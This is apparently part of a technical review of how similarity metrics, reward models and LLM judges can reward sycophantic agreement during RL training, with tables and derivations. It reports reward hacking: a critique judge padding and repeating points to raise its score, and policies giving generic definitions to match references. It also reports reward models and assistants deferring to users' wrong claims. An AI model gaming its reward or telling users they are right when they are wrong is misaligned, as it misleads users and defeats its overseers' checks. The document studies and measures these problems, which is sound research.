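In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), Li, Chang and colleagues compared models trained on four rewards. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the response and reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. BERTScore matches each token in one text with the token in the other whose embedding is most similar, averages these similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages.

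The paper's own reward, PrefBERT, is a 150-million-parameter network trained on 19,000 rated examples. It takes the reference and response together as input, but not the prompt, and predicts a quality rating. The fourth reward was a 3-billion-parameter reward model that uses the prompt and response but no reference.

They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on a mixture of Reddit questions, general instructions and writing tasks. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated the 3-billion-parameter models' responses to 150 prompts, without seeing the models' names. The table shows the share of responses rated 4 or higher and the average length of the larger model's responses.

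| Training reward | 1.5B, rated by GPT-4 | 3B, rated by GPT-4 | 3B, rated by people | Words per response, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.87% | 53.22% | 37.80% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.79% | 40.74% | 41.66% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 6.50% | 47.89% | 41.46% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 65.37% | 70.70% | 51.0% | 258 |
| 3B reward model | 65.73% | 71.55% | 31.7% | 710 |

Training on BERTScore made the smaller model much worse. On Reddit questions alone, its success rate fell from 49.16% to 0.90%. GPT-4 rated the larger model worse after training, while human raters found it slightly better. They disagreed even more about the policy trained with the reward model, whose responses averaged 710 words. The length seems to have raised GPT-4's ratings but not the human ones.

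Both GPT-4 and the human raters preferred PrefBERT to the two simpler metrics. The human result needs some caution because the raters were also the researchers. The model names were hidden, but the raters may still have been able to tell which model was which, because 81% of PrefBERT's responses used Markdown, compared with 24% of BERTScore's.

The references probably explain part of the damage, because a reward that pulls responses towards weak references tends to make the responses weaker. Many of the references were casual Reddit comments, and supervised fine-tuning on them lowered the smaller model's success rate to 14.64%. PrefBERT used the same references, but it had learned from human ratings which differences matter, and this may have helped it avoid penalising responses that were better than the reference.

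*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a weaker version of the same problem in a different task, where a model reconstructs a text from another model's internal activations. Training on pairs chosen by BERTScore left BERTScore almost unchanged, and the reconstructions kept slightly less of the gist and detail. Training on an LLM judge's scores for either gist or detail improved both, even though BERTScore fell.

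### How models game similarity to a reference

A policy can also raise its similarity to a reference without giving a better answer. When Li and colleagues asked the models trained with ROUGE-L and BERTScore as rewards to sort several AI technologies into categories, the models often just defined each technology. Generic definitions share a subject and vocabulary with many possible references, so they are likely to get a moderate score.

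In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to compare two responses, write a critique and then name the better response. Part of the judge's reward depended on how closely its critique matched one written by a person. A language model, not an encoder, extracted the points in each critique and measured the overlap.

The reward first measured overlap by recall, the share of the person's points that also appear in the judge's critique. The judge learned to write far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell. Recall makes this easy because it doesn't penalize extra points. If a person made two points, a critique with one of them and nothing else has a recall of 0.5, while a critique with 20 points that include both has a recall of 1.

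The team then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's points that match the person's. This lowers the score of the 20-point critique to about 0.18, well below the 0.67 for the critique with one correct point. But after longer training, the judge began repeating identical critiques. Its output became very long, the similarity reward rose, and it chose less accurately between responses. The team had to tell the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for these episodes, so it isn't clear how large the effects were.

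A similar trick for a false-premise prompt would be to include both answers. A reply that says Sydney is Australia's capital and later mentions that many sources name Canberra could cover much of a correct reference answer without correcting the user.

Others have anticipated this kind of gaming. Wang, Wong and Belkin subtract 1 from the reward when a response repeats a passage longer than both 100 characters and a tenth of the reference. They added this as a precaution, since training was stable without it. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) covers multi-step agents, whose retries and routine actions can closely match a successful reference attempt without making progress. Its method credits each step of the reference at most once, and only if the agent moves forward through the reference.

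Those rules stop repetition, but they don't check whether an answer is true. Wang, Wang and colleagues check this in their setting by giving credit for a similar critique only when the judge also picks the right response. Their judge averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks with the extra reward for critiques and 61.6% without it. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) uses a related design for questions with a known final answer. It adds 1 to the reward when the response's final answer exactly matches the correct one, and uses the cosine to score the explanation.

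In the Sydney example, the full correction scores only 0.014 higher than the detailed agreement when *s* is 0.3, but an extra point for answering "Canberra" would raise the difference to 1.014. This check needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare, which many open-ended replies don't have.

### Whether the studies included false premises

None of these studies reports a separate result for prompts in which the user states something false. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* used only short, artificial tasks. Two of the others used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions likely to elicit common misconceptions. Repeating misconceptions is related to sycophancy, but TruthfulQA doesn't measure sycophancy because it doesn't compare leading and neutral versions of the same question.

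The TruthfulQA results are mildly reassuring. Wang, Wong and Belkin trained three models on two datasets. With the smaller encoder, the similarity reward gave a higher TruthfulQA score than supervised fine-tuning in all six cases and a higher score than the untrained model in five, though some of the differences were tiny. In the sixth, training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the similarity reward lowered its score from 56.37 to 53.83, but supervised fine-tuning lowered it further, to 48.86.

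Lins and Xu found almost no change. In the version with one correct option and no search results, their model scored 37.33% both before and after training. Its average accuracy at checking claims about climate, health and offensive language was 77.80% before and 78.26% after. They acknowledge that their method treats the dataset's answers as true when some may not be.

The PrefBERT experiment almost certainly included many questions with false premises. Over 10,000 of its training questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where one user asked how power plants store current and the most popular reply began by explaining that they don't. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found a false assumption in about 25% of the questions it sampled from that forum. At that rate, the PrefBERT training set would contain about 2,600 such questions. Another team's stricter count, which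 excluded partly false assumptions, found 10%, which would mean about 1,000.

The forum's replies are also a good source of correct references, because the most popular comment usually points out the mistake. But the correction could be hard to detect with a similarity score. In a sample of 50 questions, 68% of the replies signalled the correction with particular words, mostly negations, and 80% of those signals were in the first sentence. The replies in the dataset averaged about 93 words, so a response could match most of a reply's explanation and differ mainly in the few words that tell the user they are wrong.

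Li and colleagues report one score for all the questions from this forum, so their results don't show whether training on BERTScore made the models correct users less often. The *CREPE* dataset already marks which of its questions contain a false assumption and supplies a correction for each. Running the trained models on questions with and without false assumptions would show whether training worsened corrections more than other answers.

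## Reward models and LLM judges: agreement learned from preferences

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so it needs no reference answer. It can learn to favour agreement even when the raters usually prefer the truth.

### A score that depends on prompt and response together

Unlike a cosine, which compares two separately computed embeddings, a reward model reads the prompt and the response together. Its output layer computes

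$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

where *h* is the internal vector for the last token, *w* is a learned list of weights and *b* is a constant. Because *h* depends on both texts at once, one direction in it can represent whether the reply answers the question correctly. Another can represent whether the reply agrees with the user.

Suppose *h* has only two entries. The first, *c*, is 1 for a correct reply and −1 for a wrong one. The second, *a*, is 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and −1 for one that disagrees. Their weights are *w*_c and *w*_a. When the user is right, the correct reply outscores the wrong one by 2(*w*_c + *w*_a). When the user is wrong, the reply that corrects them outscores the one that agrees by 2(*w*_c − *w*_a).

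If every user in the training data is right, the data determine only the sum of the weights on correctness and agreement. A model that rewards only correctness fits such data exactly as well as one that rewards only agreement. An optimizer that starts with both weights at zero would raise them equally, and the trained model would give a correction and a sycophantic reply the same score.

In real data, some users are mistaken. Suppose raters choose the correct reply 90% of the time when the user is right and 60% of the time when the user is wrong. The standard formula for preferences then gives *w*_c = 0.65 and *w*_a = 0.45. These raters favour the correct reply in both situations, but the model learns to give agreement about two-thirds as much weight as correctness.

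### What raters preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early attempt to find out whether human preferences reward sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and how well a reply matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

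$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \varphi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they don't differ, and αᵢ measures how much the feature counts. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model).

No single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. As in the two-entry example, truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win.

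This analysis didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing replies on a public website, and Community Alignment has annotators from five countries. A language model classified each user's claim into categories such as valid, invalid and contested. It also rated how far each reply agreed with the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The model matched human labels about 92% and 93% of the time on two sets of examples.

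The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points. In HH-RLHF, for example, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, and the rest were ties.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
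| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF fairly well, since its margin falls from 14.5 points for valid factual claims to 3.4 for invalid moral ones. It doesn't fit Chatbot Arena, where the largest margin in the table is for invalid claims about morals or relationships. People voting there may have liked being told they were right.

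The differences between datasets matter to developers because they show that the preference for agreement depends on who rates the replies and what the instructions ask for. CARP, the method described earlier, relies on raters to favour accurate replies, which looks safer with Community Alignment than with Chatbot Arena.

These margins count raters' choices, whereas Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps in trained models. The margins also depend on the grader identifying agreement without being influenced by those choices. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a careful way to do this for another preference dataset. The judge is given both replies in random order, with no indication of which was preferred, and rates both neutral if the prompt takes no stance.

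### Persuasive agreement against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant on 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, the user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The team wrote a bare correction for each one and had a language model write two more replies, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed with the user persuasively.

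The preference model scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a bias towards agreement than it seems, because the two replies differed in much more than stance. The team had generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each prompt and kept the one that a related preference model scored highest. The bare correction was a short human-written reply that gave no reasons.

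The explained correction is a fairer comparison, and it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply. On the hardest misconceptions, though, the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of reply also usually chose the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't look anything up. They were also judging someone else's belief, so a wish to hear their own views confirmed can't explain their mistakes.

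Gaps in factual knowledge could also explain some of the preference model's mistakes. The team measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, so the hardest misconceptions were those a closely related model rated most likely to be true. A preference model with the same gaps would favour the reply that endorsed the misconception whether or not the user had expressed it.

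The team tested these scores with best-of-N sampling, in which a developer uses them to choose among replies. They told a model to write sycophantic replies, sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one the preference model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic. An ideal scorer that always chose a truthful reply when there was one would have ended up with about 25%, because about a quarter of these misconceptions had no truthful reply among the 4,096.

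Selecting with the preference model still reduced sycophancy in this test, though much less than the ideal scorer would have. In a separate test with up to 32 ordinary replies per prompt, choosing the highest-scoring reply also made the model less likely to change its answers to suit the user or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The same preference model did even better when the team began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, so it had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

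### Five reward models given a hint

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, designed a test that largely rules out ignorance of the correct answer as an explanation for agreement with the user. They took questions on general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning from PlausibleQA, BigBench, GSM8K-MC and MMLU. For each reward model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct answer above every wrong option. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer, such as "I think the answer is Sydney", and scored the options again.

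This is the sharper check described at the start, in which only the user's stated belief changes and the replies stay the same. The table shows how often each reward model favoured the user's suggestion when the suggestion was wrong and when it was right. A perfect model would score 0 in the first column and 1 in the second.

| Reward model | Favoured a wrong suggestion | Favoured a correct suggestion |
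|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.633 | 0.602 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 0.583 | 0.996 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.431 | 0.840 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.308 | 0.893 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.237 | 0.959 |

DeBERTa is an older and much weaker reward model. The other four performed well on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark used to test CARP, and the Llama-based Skywork model ranked first on it at the time.

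In the second column, the user suggests the correct answer. Every model had already scored that answer highest before the hint, so a preference for agreement should keep it there. DeBERTa nevertheless stopped favouring it in about 40% of cases. Adding any sentence to the prompt probably disturbs DeBERTa's rankings, and this may also account for some of its 63% for wrong suggestions.

Allen AI's model abandoned a correct answer 58% of the time when the user suggested a wrong one. It almost never did so when the user supported the correct answer, so the 58% is much clearer evidence of deference. Skywork's best model deferred much less often, but it still abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one nearly a quarter of the time.

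The rates behind these averages vary widely by subject. Allen AI's model favoured the wrong suggestion 75.6% of the time on the mathematics questions and 26.5% on PlausibleQA. For the Skywork model based on Llama, the rates were 51.0% and 11.7%. A model can score the right answer highest by only a small margin, and a wrong suggestion may overturn a narrow preference in mathematics more easily than a preference for a well-known fact.

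### How similarity scores would do on the same test

Neither kind of similarity score would likely produce results like these. Suppose the user asks for Australia's capital and adds "I think the answer is Sydney". The two replies are "The answer is Sydney" and "The answer is Canberra". Similarity to the prompt would probably favour Sydney because the user's message already contains that name. If the user had suggested Canberra, it would favour Canberra for the same reason. The rates for prompt similarity would therefore be close to 1 in both columns.

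If the reference were "The answer is Canberra", similarity to it would give 0 and 1, whatever the user said. A score that depended on neither the user's opinion nor the truth would be about 0.5 in both cases. Allen AI's 0.583 and 0.996 fit none of these patterns. Its score must depend on both the user's opinion and the truth, and the opinion outweighs the truth more often than it should.

These reward models learned from preference data to give the user's stance too much weight, so their deference is not evidence that distances between embeddings favour agreement. Training on different preferences could weaken that deference. Raters in Community Alignment, for instance, showed almost no overall preference for agreeable replies. Changing the raters does not change a cosine computed with a fixed encoder, and many encoders give stance too little weight.

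Preference data may not be the only cause of this deference. The three Skywork models were trained in the same way from different language models, and they favoured wrong suggestions at rates from 0.24 to 0.43. The starting model evidently affects how deferential the reward model is, perhaps because a stronger starting model represents correctness more clearly.

### Removing the agreement direction

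If one direction in the internal vector represents agreement, a developer could try to remove it. Fein and colleagues located the direction with a difference-of-means probe. They collected the internal vectors *h* for replies that gave the user's suggested answer and for replies that gave another answer, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{agree}} - \bar h_{\text{disagree}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{agree}} - \bar h_{\text{disagree}}\|}$$

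Dividing by the length makes *p* a vector of length 1. The amount of agreement in any reply's vector is then *p* · *h*, and subtracting that amount along *p* leaves a vector with none:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *p* is (0, 1), the new vector is (3, 0). The output layer then scores this vector as usual, without retraining. Since that layer is linear, the reward falls by (*p* · *h*)(*w* · *p*), the amount of agreement in the reply multiplied by the layer's weight on agreement.

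The method worked well for length. Allen AI's model had scored correct but wordy solutions to maths problems above incorrect ones only 56.2% of the time, and removing a length direction raised this to 75.5%. Accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed.

The results were much worse for agreement. The table shows the effect of removing the direction, as simple averages across the four benchmarks. Wrong suggestions again come from questions the model had answered correctly without a hint, and correct suggestions from questions it had got wrong, where following the user helps.

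| Reward model | Wrong suggestion: before → after | Correct suggestion: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |

Harmful agreement fell by about 5.5 percentage points on average, while useful agreement fell by about 24. Allen AI's model lost most of its useful agreement with almost no benefit. On the mathematics questions, its rate of favouring the wrong suggestion rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

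A user's opinion is evidence about the answer, and removing it hurts most when the reward model is mistaken. The two-entry example, with weights of 0.65 for correctness and 0.45 for agreement, shows how this can contribute to the loss. If the user suggests the right answer but the reward model wrongly scores a different answer as correct, the right answer trails by 2 × (0.65 − 0.45), or 0.4, which some other feature of the reply might easily make up. Without the agreement term, it trails by 1.3.

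The other reason is that *p* probably contains more than agreement. Fein and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could use the reward model's internal vectors to tell agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. The scores ranged from 0.491 to 0.771 across the five models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For length, the same kind of classifier scored 0.996 on Allen AI's model, and 0.509 after the team removed one direction.

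This suggests a limit on simple repairs in general. The output layer is also linear, so it would be hard to retrain that layer alone to reward agreement with a truth without also rewarding agreement with a mistake. The earlier layers would first have to represent the difference more clearly. Correcting one direction can also shift the reward onto another bias.

### Deleting the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much reward models depend on the prompt by removing or replacing it. The reward models scored solutions to maths problems and had learned from labels of correctness, not human preferences. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it judged best after seeing the original question, no question or a question from a different problem. The table shows average accuracy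 on four benchmarks for two pairs of models.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Solution and its question | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution and a different question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

The Llama results are more informative because there was more room for improvement. The reward model's choices raised accuracy by 10.4 points when it was given the question and by 7.4 points, about 71% as much, when it was not.

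Xu and colleagues take this to mean that reward models check a solution's internal consistency, with little understanding of the problem. But in the last row, showing the wrong question eliminated the whole benefit, so the reward model was clearly using the question when it had one. Solutions to maths problems also tend to repeat the problem's numbers and conditions, and the reward model could infer much of the missing question from these.

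These models never learned from preferences, so the experiment is not direct evidence about sycophancy. It does show that a reward model can judge a reply partly from the reply alone, and that it loses this ability when the prompt conflicts with the reply. A correction always conflicts with part of the prompt, so a model that had learned to look for consistency between prompt and solution might give corrections lower scores, although nobody has shown this for the models in the experiment.

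Deleting the whole question also removes too much to test for agreement. A better test would delete only the sentence that gives the user's opinion. If the correction then scored higher relative to the agreeing reply, the opinion would be the likely cause. Fein's team made the same comparison in reverse by adding an opinion to a neutral question.

### Judges and the user's opinion

An LLM judge can reason about an answer before giving a verdict, and it needs no preference training beyond what its underlying model has had. But that model may be sycophantic. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that a policy trained on an AI judge's verdicts can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

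*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared how the same models behave as judges and as assistants whose user disagrees with them. It tested eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models, which newer generations have since replaced, on multiple-choice questions from five datasets. Each model first answered a question, and the researchers then found a different answer from another model. In the judge format, the model saw both answers at once and had to pick the more accurate one. In the conversation format, a user presented the other answer as a rebuttal, with its full reasoning.

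GPT-4.1 gave up a correct answer 23.5% of the time after the user's rebuttal, compared with 13.4% as a judge. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 80.3% and 43.4%. Only GPT-4o mini gave up correct answers more often as a judge (35.7%) than after a rebuttal (26.8%). Users who simply told the model what the answer should be persuaded it more often than users who explained why.

The first two columns of this table are averages over the eight models. The last two estimate the models' final accuracy if the challenger is right in half of disputes or in a tenth of them. Both estimates assume that one of the two answers is right and that the model settles on one of the two.

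| Format | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer | Accuracy, challenger right 50% | Accuracy, challenger right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 31% | 56% | 62% | 68% |
| Rebuttal with reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61% | 56% |
| Bare assertion | 76% | 93% | 59% | 31% |

Compared with the judge format, a user's bare assertions made the models give up right answers 45 percentage points more often and wrong answers 37 points more often. When challengers are right half the time, these effects largely offset each other, so the extra deference lowers accuracy only slightly. The harm is severe when challengers are usually wrong. A benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong users can therefore make a deferential model look harmless, even if it would do badly on false-premise prompts.

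The judge format still doesn't guarantee neutrality during training. Kim and Khashabi's judges saw a question and two answers, with no sign of what a user believed. A judge that scores replies to "The capital of Australia is Sydney, isn't it?" does see the user's belief, so it is somewhere between the two formats. In their experiment, the judge also saw both answers together, while the assistant saw the second only after committing to the first, so the results can't show how much of the difference between the formats comes from deference to a person.

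The underlying model also matters a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, prompts that invited unwarranted agreement. The models' rates of unwarranted agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Placing a short profile of the user before the prompt raised the average rate by about 7 percentage points. The models were acting as assistants, so these rates don't carry over directly to judging, but a developer has good reason to leave such profiles out of a judge's instructions.

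Giving the judge a reference answer could also help, because it supplies the truth independently of the user. The judge in Sinha's test of plausible errors similarly benefited from having the source documents. But a judge may not follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies failures that arise when a judge relies on its own knowledge instead. It writes the verdict as *v* = LLM(*q*, *r*, *c*), where *q* is the question, *r* the reference and *c* the candidate answer. An ideal judge would accept *c* only if it is correct according to *r*. In a leading question, *q* contains the user's opinion, which may also lead the judge to depart from the reference.

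### Grading instructions that reward agreement

A developer can also build agreement into a judge by accident, through the grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

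For each value, the team also wrote opposite instructions that played the value down. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each set of instructions, using a judge's scores as the reward, and tested the trained models with prompts that invited unwarranted agreement.

After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for models trained to play it down and 37.89% for models trained with a neutrally instructed judge. Models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often than those trained to play it down for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 percentage points.

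The effect is consistent but small, and the design probably overstates how often it would happen by chance. The team had searched more than 3,600 values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. Some of the 20 random values they tried instead increased inappropriate agreement, while others reduced it. The experiment also used only one small model. But the average difference for the selected values rose from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped.

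## How training turns a small gap into behaviour

In the experiment with grading instructions, the effect of a judge's preferences on the model grew almost ninefold between step 10 and step 1,000. Shapira and colleagues explain mathematically how a preference in any reward, including cosine similarity, becomes a change in behaviour.

### How the optimal policy weights each response

For a given prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, π_base:

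$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*y*)/π_base(*y*)) over the responses the new policy writes. It is 0 if the policy hasn't changed. The number β sets the strength of optimisation, and a larger β makes drifting cheaper. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

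where *Z* is the average of *e*^(β*r*) over the original model's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for *r*(*y*) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes (log *Z* − KL(π ‖ π\*))/β. The first term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

Training therefore multiplies each response's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Let *a*(*y*) be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The share of agreeing responses then changes by

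$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(a(y),\, e^{\beta r(y)}\big)}{Z}$$

with the covariance taken over the original model's responses. On a false-premise prompt, sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than the rest.

### The calculation for two groups

Suppose a share *p* of the original responses agree. Let *m*₁ be the average weight of those responses and *m*₀ the average weight of the others. The new share *p*′ satisfies

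$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If every agreeing response scores higher than every other response by the same gap Δ, the ratio *m*₁/*m*₀ is *e*^(βΔ). In the three-coordinate model, with similarity to the prompt as the score, the detailed agreement scored 0.169 higher than the correction when *s* was 1 and 0.0165 higher when *s* was 0.3.

If a model agrees 30% of the time, its odds of agreement are 0.43. With β at 10, the larger gap multiplies those odds by *e*^1.69, or 5.4, and raises agreement to about 70%. The smaller gap multiplies them by 1.18 and raises agreement to about 34%. Only the product of β and the gap matters, so multiplying the score by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten.

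A model also writes replies other than these two, so the next table adds a few restatements and bare denials. Again, β is 10 and the encoder is barely sensitive to stance (*s* = 0.3).

| Reply | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.817 | 65% | 43% |
| Bare denial | 0.980 | 5% | 17% |
| Agreement with detail | 0.833 | 25% | 19% |
| Restatement | 1.000 | 5% | 21% |

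Agreement rises from 30% to 40%, and restatements account for the whole increase. Detailed agreement becomes less common, while bare denials more than triple. The model has mainly learned to stop adding information, as expected from the scores in the prompt comparison.

### When the average gap is enough

When β is small, *e*^(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change in agreement is approximately

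$$\beta\, p(1-p) \times (\text{mean reward of agreeing responses} - \text{mean reward of the others})$$

Under weak optimisation, agreement rises if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. For the gap of 0.0165, this approximation gives 33.5%, almost the same as the exact answer. For the gap of 0.169, it gives 65.5%, about four percentage points too low.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the change in agreement, because a few responses with very high rewards come to dominate the average weight. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while most corrections have 0 and a few have a much higher reward. If 10% of corrections have a reward of 3, the average for corrections is 0.3, so the mean gap favours agreement. Agreement then rises from 30% to 34% when β is 0.5, but falls from 30% to 7% when β is 2. Rare agreeing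 responses with very high rewards could cause the opposite reversal.

Something similar can happen when a reward model learns from raters. If the standard preference formula fits the raters exactly, the mean gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. Lopsided comparisons have a lot of influence on that average. Suppose 95% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57% of comparisons overall, but the mean gap is slightly negative (−0.08). Win margins like those that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured therefore can't by themselves show which way training will push a model.

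### Why a confident policy hardly moves

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. With the gap of 0.169 and β = 10, a model that starts at 30% agreement gains 40 percentage points, but one that starts at 1% gains only about 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect nearly disappears when the model is confident in the right answer regardless of what the user believes.

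That is true for moderate β, but the odds of agreement still grow by the same factor wherever they start. Raising agreement from 1% to 50% requires the product of β and the gap to reach 4.6, which means a β of about 27 when the gap is 0.169. A confident model therefore needs a larger β before its behaviour changes, and only a model that never agrees stays the same at every β.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, saw this in actual training. Training a small Qwen model on school maths problems with GRPO raised its average success rate from 21% to 37.5%. Among the problems Mroueh tracked, those with a starting success rate of 0 barely improved.

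Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to make Qwen3-8B sycophantic. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with a smaller bonus for confident wording. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Its accuracy on 1,000 exam questions was 55.6% before training and 54.9% after 750 steps, and the match between its confidence and its accuracy did not change significantly.

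Sahoo attributes the small effect partly to the model's resistance to agreeing. This is plausible because GRPO can reinforce agreement only if some sampled responses agree. Sahoo used groups of four, and a model that agrees 5% of the time would produce no agreeing responses in 81% of those groups. But three prompts are too few to establish how confident the model was, and the exam didn't measure how often the model agreed with users.

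### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling has an analogous formula. Let *U*(*y*) be the share of the original model's responses that score no higher than *y*. Choosing the best of *N* responses changes the share that agree by

$$N\,\text{Cov}\big(a(y),\, U(y)^{N-1}\big)$$

Choosing the highest-scoring of *N* responses depends only on how they rank. If 30% of responses agree with the prompt and every agreeing response scores higher than every other response, the chosen one agrees unless none of the *N* samples does. The agreement rate is then 1 − 0.7^*N*, which is 51% for two samples and 94% for eight, whether the score gap is 0.169 or 0.0165.

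The size of the gap matters once the two groups' scores overlap. Suppose scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. With two samples, the gap of 0.169 still raises agreement to 51%, but the gap of 0.0165 raises it only to 34%.

### What GRPO's standardisation changes

GRPO trains on standardised advantages, not on the rewards themselves. If a group has only two reward levels, with a share *p* of responses at the upper one, the advantages are

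$$A_{\text{upper}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{lower}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When 30% of responses agree and agreement scores higher, each agreeing response gets an advantage of 1.53 and each of the others gets −0.65. The size of the gap cancels out, so a gap of 0.0165 has the same effect as one of 0.169. Mroueh derives these values for rewards of 0 and 1. They hold for any two reward levels because shifting or rescaling the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*

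Mroueh also calculates how the share at the upper level grows when training repeats the optimisation in rounds. If κ is the weight on the drift penalty (the inverse of β), the odds after round *n* are

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

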